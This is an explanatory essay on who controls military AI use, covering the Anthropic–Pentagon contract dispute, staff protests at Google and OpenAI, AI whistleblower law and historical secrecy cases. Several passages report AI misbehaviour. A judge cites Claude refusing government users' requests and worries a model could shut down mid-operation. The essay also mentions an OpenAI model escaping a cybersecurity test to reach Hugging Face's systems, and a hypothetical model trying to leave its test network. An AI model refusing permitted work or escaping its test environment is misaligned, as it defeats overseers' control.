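American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and launches a strike on its own.

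These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude to do, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The company was entitled to object to violations, but if officials had used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, it would probably have learned of this only if someone told it.

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would not prevent every use the company feared.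 For instance, officials might lawfully obtain many separate records about a person and have a model combine them into a detailed picture of that person's life.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, from December 2025. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. Both sides also argued their case in public.

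Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree.

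At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The formal notices arrived later that day.

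### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products might be sabotaged or tampered with. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger under the older law as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups, but neither law's definition of the risk mentions foreign companies. Congress assigned challenges under the newer law, from 2018, to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

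| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage an information technology product or manipulate its design or operation |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Exclusion unlawful, August 27 | Exclusion lawful, by 2 to 1, September 25 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |

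The different wording may partly explain why the judges disagreed, since it is easier to call an American supplier "any person" than an "adversary". But the wording cannot explain why they reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motives.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures without that speech.

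Lin's main evidence was what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael, in his memorandum justifying the exclusion, had complained that Anthropic was increasingly hostile in the press. She also noted that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for as long as it had used Claude, and that nobody there had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

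The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because officials had kept negotiating as though a deal were near. In April, government agencies began discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. That would be odd if they seriously suspected the company of sabotage, although an agency might accept a supplier's help in one setting but not rely on it in another.

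Michael's four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to the deployed models, and the government then argued instead that the company could secretly alter a future version before delivering it. Lin found no evidence that it would. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that the general ban on doing business with the company exceeded what the law allows. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier.

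The lawsuit also made information public. The Pentagon showed Anthropic the documents behind its decision only after the company sued, and the court record now includes the memorandum and parts of the private negotiations. The dispute has revealed a good deal about what the military asks of AI suppliers, though it would have revealed much less if the Pentagon had classified its reasons.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

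The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict. War helped the government even though nobody claimed combat immunity, because the judges were reluctant to manage how the military got technology while it was fighting.

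Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concluded that officials could reasonably doubt whether Claude would do what they needed. He noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks, and that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he worried that an overly restricted model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

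Katsas rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. He also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterward. Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The majority left it to the president and the defense secretary to weigh the risks of using AI against the risks of restricting it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

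Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May she said she saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion a "spectacular overreach". Her distinction between open restrictions and sabotage makes practical sense. Sabotage is dangerous because the buyer does not know about it, while a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or go to someone else.

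Katsas's best answer is that an honest company can still supply an unpredictable model. Nobody can list in advance every request that Claude will refuse, and Anthropic's good intentions do not help a soldier who is relying on it. But other companies' models are unpredictable too. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude is technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The Pentagon therefore needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular, and the evidence for one was weak.

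For example, Katsas treated the dispute over the overseas operation as a source of real uncertainty. Lin found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and that the record did not show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Lin also found that the company had done nothing to stop the operation. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object.

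Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic warned that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on Congress's stated concerns. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

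### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democracy. Voters elect the president, who directs the military, and the Congress that writes the laws limiting it, but they did not elect Amodei. If every supplier could add its own rules, commanders might have to check several companies' policies before using their equipment. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, made this argument in a statement the institute published. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but not that it can become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

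The argument has some support in the negotiations. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a general would not want to call Anthropic for an exception during an attack.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that a supplier may decline to sell something for a use it considers unsafe, especially when it knows the product better than the buyer. If an engine maker refuses to certify its engine for a particular aircraft, the air force remains in command and can buy another engine. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. Anthropic's claim to expertise is much stronger for autonomous weapons, where the question is partly whether Claude works, than for surveillance, where it was mostly objecting to what the law permits.

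These two arguments are largely compatible. If the Pentagon had let the contract end and bought from someone else, elected officials would have kept control of military policy and Anthropic would have kept its limits. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used security law instead of using these ordinary procurement channels. Thayer's argument justifies refusing to depend on Anthropic, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' military work. It does little to justify forbidding a defense contractor to use Claude for its own payroll, as Hegseth's February order would have done.

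The Pentagon has treated other companies more gently than Anthropic. Google declined to seek further work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, after its staff protested. Trope recounts in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that Google won other defense and intelligence contracts within three years. He adds that the Pentagon usually keeps considering bids even from contractors whose contracts it has terminated for default, such as the two firms behind the failed A-12 stealth aircraft.

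Google let its contract run out, however, and could not easily have quit sooner. Trope explains that standard defense contracts require a contractor to keep working during a dispute, which commercial contracts seldom do. A firm that stops anyway risks breaching the contract and damaging the performance record that officials consult before awarding new work. An AI developer that wants limits on military use therefore has to get them into the contract at the start, when it knows least about what the military will do with the model.

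### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they all took effect, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, more than 20 times the contract's maximum annual value. Anthropic was trying to prove that it had been harmed, and Lin's injunction prevented some of the damage. But independent evidence also suggests that customers were alarmed. Trade associations reported that government contractors were ending contracts and freezing partnerships, and one Anthropic partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

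Most of the business Anthropic stood to lose came from companies that had no complaint about Claude. An ordinary customer can withdraw only its own business, but the Pentagon can also influence everyone who wants to sell to it. Lin struck down the broadest version of this pressure. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld still keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, and many firms may find it simpler to stop using Claude than to separate their military work from the rest. After the ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Claude entirely.

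Suppose another developer would give up to $300 million a year to keep its model out of autonomous weapons. It will refuse the Pentagon if that costs it only a $100 million contract, but it will probably agree if refusing could also cost it $2 billion in sales to other companies, even though its opinion of autonomous weapons has not changed. The buying power that lets the Pentagon insist on rigorous security tests also lets it penalize a supplier for setting a safety limit.

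The courts give a developer in that position only limited protection. Lin's First Amendment ruling depends on Anthropic's public statements, so a company that refused privately would have a weaker retaliation claim. It could still argue that the exclusion laws did not apply to it or that officials had skipped required steps. If Katsas's reading of the 2018 law stands, those arguments will be harder to win too.

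### How rival companies responded

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the government was breaking with Anthropic. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor at a difficult time, so his description is not good evidence of what the contract contains.

On May 1, while the D.C. Circuit case was still pending, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. Under Hegseth's January order, such agreements must allow any lawful use. A developer could still train its model to refuse some requests, or write down principles it expects the military to respect. But it has no contractual right to forbid a lawful use, and on a classified network it is unlikely to find out how its model is used. Limits then depend mainly on government lawyers' view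 of what is lawful, which may be secret. The military also seems to want fewer limits inside the models. In contract records obtained by The Intercept, it asked for a tool that rarely refuses.

Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's limits. If there had been only one capable supplier, the Pentagon would have had to accept that supplier's limits, use legal compulsion or do without the model. When there are several, a company that keeps its limits loses the work to one that does not, and the military still gets a model without them. The developers could have avoided this by all insisting on the same two limits, though an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer might have raised antitrust problems.

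Technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic in court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. The associations worried that their own members could face the same treatment without any findings or process. They were defending suppliers in general, which does not commit any company to keeping a limit of its own.

### Investors

Investors were divided, at least publicly, over what they wanted from Anthropic. Some contacted the company with concerns about the government's measures. A group of values-led investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but they were defending a safety limit the company had already chosen. In neither case did investors make a reluctant developer adopt such a limit.

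Investors have reason to care about accidents that would lower their shares' value, but they can lose no more than they invested, and they gain if a risky project succeeds. An investor who owns shares in several AI developers might prefer them all to be careful, since an accident at one could hurt the others. But that investor would still lose money on any developer that gave up a large customer over a safety limit.

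Anthropic's shareholders will have little say in such choices. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that its share structure gives public investors almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost all other matters, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control only if fewer than three of them remain in the company for 90 days.

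This arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to turn down a profitable contract. If a majority of public shareholders wanted it to accept the Pentagon's terms, they could not replace the board. But they also could not do so if the founders dropped both limits, or if shareholders wanted more safety testing than management did. The trust could push back through the directors it elects, but its powers can be amended and it does not answer to the public. The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing their votes, so a fall in the share price may also affect them less than it would most controlling owners.

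Public shareholders can still sell their shares or sue, and the threat of lawsuits over misleading statements gives a listed company a reason to disclose a serious accident or trouble with a major customer. But Anthropic may be unable to tell shareholders much about its classified work, so they may not learn of dangers that would lead them to sell.

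## Employees at AI companies and workers with security clearances

If classified work poses a danger, some of the people doing it will know, though shareholders may never hear of it. Google's staff have protested against military contracts since 2018, which is the longest-running test of what employees can do about such work.

### Google and Project Maven

In the spring of 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, Truthout reported. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not seek another Maven contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because the work might conflict with those principles.

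The Google employees' protest against Project Maven is still the clearest case of AI employees changing what their company did. It did not stop Maven, because Palantir and other contractors continued the work. A wider group of tech workers had also petitioned Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, according to Fortune (2018), but those companies kept their military business.

Google later took on more defense work itself, winning a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplying its Gemini models to three million Pentagon personnel, The Next Web reported. In 2024, staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, asked for a review of how military customers used their technology. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance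 from its principles, less than seven years after making it, and the staff who had won the promise had no way to enforce it.

### Google's classified agreement

A year later, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", some Google staff tried to stop their own company from agreeing to the same terms. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), the research scientist Alex Turner writes that he expected Google to ignore the loss of 100 ordinary engineers, but perhaps not the loss of a few people it could hardly replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

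About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to block any deal without limits on such weapons and on mass surveillance. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave. Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract limits and oversight rules. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft, but he never heard what they concluded.

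The campaign may have slowed the deal. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that the brief had reminded Pentagon officials of the Maven protests, and that some feared Google would back out again.

On April 27, more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified work. They wrote that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Within about a day, news broke that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon for classified projects. The contract denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google must also help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic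 mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) think the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect these limits.

AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google in May to recognize two unions, and that one of the unions said the staff wanted to end American and Israeli military use of Google's AI. Turner left the company. Business Today (2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, a director, resigned in June and complained that nobody inside the company was debating the deal.

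Two more DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, left in October. Liguori, who first worked on AI for electricity grids, had stopped working the day after the deal became public, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI and could see little of it. In the same BBC report, which Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes at length, Liguori said that her contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for life. Google responded that it reviews public sector contracts against its AI principles and protects staff who raise concerns.

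There is no public sign that any of these departures changed the agreement. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could fill the vacancies.

Nearly 5% of Google's workforce signed the Maven letter in 2018, while the 2026 letter eventually gathered about 1,000 names in a company twice as large, or roughly 0.5%. Some employees had not heard of it. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organize, and that layoffs had weakened the position of tech workers generally. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. In 2018 Google risked losing military contracts, but in 2026 it could see that Anthropic stood to lose other customers too.

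Protest achieved a little more at OpenAI. After the company signed its own Pentagon deal, staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of the deal. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted by Nolan, thought that OpenAI's published terms, unlike Google's, included a guarantee against some domestic surveillance. The effect of the staff's objections is hard to separate from that of the boycott.

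### OpenAI's board and its exit terms

Employees do not always want more oversight of their company. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its members owed their duty to a charitable mission rather than to investors, so on paper it was a powerful check on management.

Within days of Altman's removal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Other investors also pushed for his return. He returned to his post within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

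The staff had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. They could also fairly complain that the board had hardly explained itself. A law firm's review later found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, so the employees were not overruling a safety warning. But the board could not have carried out a safety decision either if nearly all the staff had been ready to leave.

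Six months later, reporters found that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and lost, or expected to lose, nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the reports and released former employees from their promises. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees speak about risks.

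Anonymous staff still supply much of what the public knows about unreleased models. In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

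Two dozen people are too few to show how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree. But customers have never used these models, so outsiders would otherwise know very little about them. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If that happened, employees would be among the few people able to report what the models do.

### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

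Employees who give such warnings risk their jobs. American legal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an engineer had foreseen this and told a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected the engineer from being fired.

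California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. It also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

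Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed whom the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A training engineer who discovers the same danger may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who warned that the military was about to use a model recklessly, but lawfully, would probably not qualify for protection.

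The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended its protections to contractors. As of late August, Congress had passed neither version.

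Retaliation is hard to prove even under a good law. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

### What a worker with a clearance may disclose

Suppose an engineer in a classified government laboratory sees in the logs that a model has tried to leave its test network. The engineer's nondisclosure agreement lasts for life. Telling the freight company or a reporter could be a crime under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison for each count. Courts generally do not let defendants argue that the public needed to know.

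Many cleared workers must also let officials review what they write about their work before they publish it, even after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without this review. The government did not argue in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over everything he had earned from it. OpenAI gave up its lifelong agreements after bad publicity, but courts will enforce the government's agreements.

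The engineer may take classified concerns to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. A 1998 law lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" this way. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass the complaint on, the employee may go directly to the committees after notifying the agency and following its instructions for protecting the classified information.

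An urgent concern can be a violation of law or a serious or flagrant problem, but the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If managers had hidden the model's escape attempt from Congress, the engineer could probably report that. A complaint that the laboratory was developing more capable models too quickly might count as a policy disagreement.

Agencies may not punish people for using these routes, including by revoking their clearances. But a worker who thinks an agency revoked a clearance in retaliation must usually appeal to officials inside the executive branch, mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance because of criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review whether the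 Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to deny him the clearance.

If a company fires an engineer, the engineer can often ask a court whether the company's stated reason was a pretext. Courts will rarely examine that question when the government denies or revokes a security clearance, although they can still hear some constitutional claims. Without a clearance, the engineer cannot work on any classified program.

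### The Trailblazer complaint

In September 2002, three retired National Security Agency (NSA) officials and a former congressional staff member, Diane Roark, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Trailblazer, an NSA program for sifting through digital communications. They said the NSA was wasting money on it and had dropped a cheaper system that worked. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the agency, gave the investigators information.

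In December 2004, the inspector general's auditors concluded that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently. Their report became public only in 2011, with most of the text blacked out. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after reportedly spending more than $1 billion.

In July 2007, FBI agents searched the homes of all four complainants while looking for the source of a newspaper story about a different NSA program. Prosecutors never charged the four, but they charged Drake, who had been in touch with a reporter, with ten felonies. They dropped all ten in 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

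The inspector general took the complaint seriously, and the audit may have helped end the program. But the audit took more than two years, long enough for an AI laboratory to replace its best model several times. The searches must also have discouraged other NSA employees from complaining, even though the FBI was investigating a separate leak.

A 2019 complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president reached Congress faster, in about six weeks. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it, and the committees learned of it because the inspector general told them it existed. Trump dismissed that inspector general the following April.

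### Resigning from a secret program

When an employee resigns, the employer loses their skills until it finds a replacement. A public reason for leaving can hurt the employer more, because other people may act on it. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that this was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that three senators were negotiating, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

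Someone who left a classified laboratory over the same fear could say that AI is dangerous, but not what the laboratory's model had done. Even close colleagues might not learn why the person left. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, before it built the first atomic bombs, after hearing that Germany had given up on its own bomb. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell other scientists why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

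Resignations would harm a state program more if it could not replace the people who left. A laboratory with 200 engineers might recover from losing 50 of them but not from losing the five who best understand how to train its model. Frontier AI depends on a small number of such people, and most could earn far more at a company. But they would have to be willing to leave, and Turner could not get even one executive to publicly threaten to resign. Resigning might be harder still during a war, when it could look disloyal. A senior scientist who resigned could also ask to brief the intelligence committees in private, and Congress could then cut the program's budget.

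A state program that buys its AI models from companies also depends on people without clearances. Google's researchers may never learn how the military uses Gemini, but they train the next version and could delay it by walking out. Pentagon officials who hesitated to rely on Google in 2026 seem to have taken that possibility seriously.

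## The Progressive case and reporting on secret programs

An engineer who cannot complain through official channels may turn to a reporter. Under American law, the government can seldom stop the reporter from publishing a secret, but it can send the engineer to prison for revealing it.

### When courts allow prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids publication in advance. The leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), concerned Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused city officials of protecting gangsters and filled its pages with antisemitic abuse. A state court shut the paper down as a public nuisance, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. It held that people the paper had libelled could sue after publication, but the state could not prevent it from publishing. The majority allowed a few exceptions,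 such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

In June 1971, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop The New York Times from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American policy in Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the study, had copied it. A court order halted the articles for about two weeks before the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three. The six justices did not agree on a single test, but Justice Potter Stewart's became the best known. He thought that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, but he would allow a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national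 security from the publication.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly that sold about 40,000 copies, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had no security clearance and had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he toured weapons plants, interviewed employees with the Energy Department's permission, and worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. When a congressman forwarded some of Morland's questions about plutonium to the department, officials classified them.

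In February 1979 The Progressive sent the Department of Energy Morland's article and asked it to check the facts. Officials answered that a significant part was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a freelance writer in a public library. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. The Act forbids people to disclose the data if they have reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and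 it lets the government ask a court to stop them.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. He found that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not available to the public. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he found that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the weapon sooner.

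Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. Those documents were between three and twenty years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied. He compared the bomb's design to the troop movements in *Near*. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct him, while wrongly letting it publish might help cause a nuclear war.

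That last argument would justify stopping almost any article about a sufficiently terrible weapon, however unlikely the article was to lead to its use. It also nearly eliminates Stewart's requirement that the damage be direct and immediate, because another government would have had to read the article, build an industry and decide to use the bomb before the article could cause that damage. Warren was more persuasive when he wrote that people could debate nuclear policy without the technical details of a bomb. The government had objected only to certain passages, and the magazine could have printed the rest.

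The editors and Morland declined security clearances because they would have had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended the closed hearings, but could not tell their clients what the government's witnesses said.

### Why the government dropped the case

While the magazine appealed, other people kept finding the same information. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found a detailed report on hydrogen bomb designs on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. Scientists at another federal laboratory complained that the government's court filings had confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have known from public sources.

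Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to a senator describing what he had deduced from published material. The Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter on September 16, 1979. The government dropped its suit because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. The injunction had lasted about six months, and no higher court decided whether it was lawful.

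Congress has not passed a born-secret law for AI. The ordinary classification rules do not cover a university researcher who independently discovers how to train a model for cyberattacks, because the discovery does not belong to the government. Warren thought he could have stopped Morland even without a statute, but after the Pentagon Papers ruling the government could not count on other judges to agree.

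A born-secret rule would also do more damage in AI than in weapons design. Few people outside government need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, but companies use much the same training methods for military models and office software. Depending on its wording, such a rule could stop a safety researcher from publishing evidence that a commercial model was dangerous.

### The voluntary press code of the Second World War

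During the Second World War, the government kept a much larger secret mainly by asking editors to help. In December 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Office of Censorship under Byron Price, a senior editor at the Associated Press. The office could open mail and block cables that crossed the border, but domestic newspapers and radio stations followed a voluntary code. It asked them not to report on subjects such as troop movements, ship positions and new weapons unless a responsible official had released the information. Unsure editors could call the office for advice. Price could complain about violations, but the code carried no penalty.

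In June 1943 Price sent newsrooms a confidential request not to mention military experiments with atomic energy. It listed uranium among several other elements, some of which had little to do with the bomb. The request was risky, because thousands of journalists could infer from it that the subject mattered. A few stories got out anyway. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press described a mysterious government town in New Mexico, and a national radio program mentioned atomic research that August. Other outlets did not follow them up, and the public first heard of the bomb when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima.

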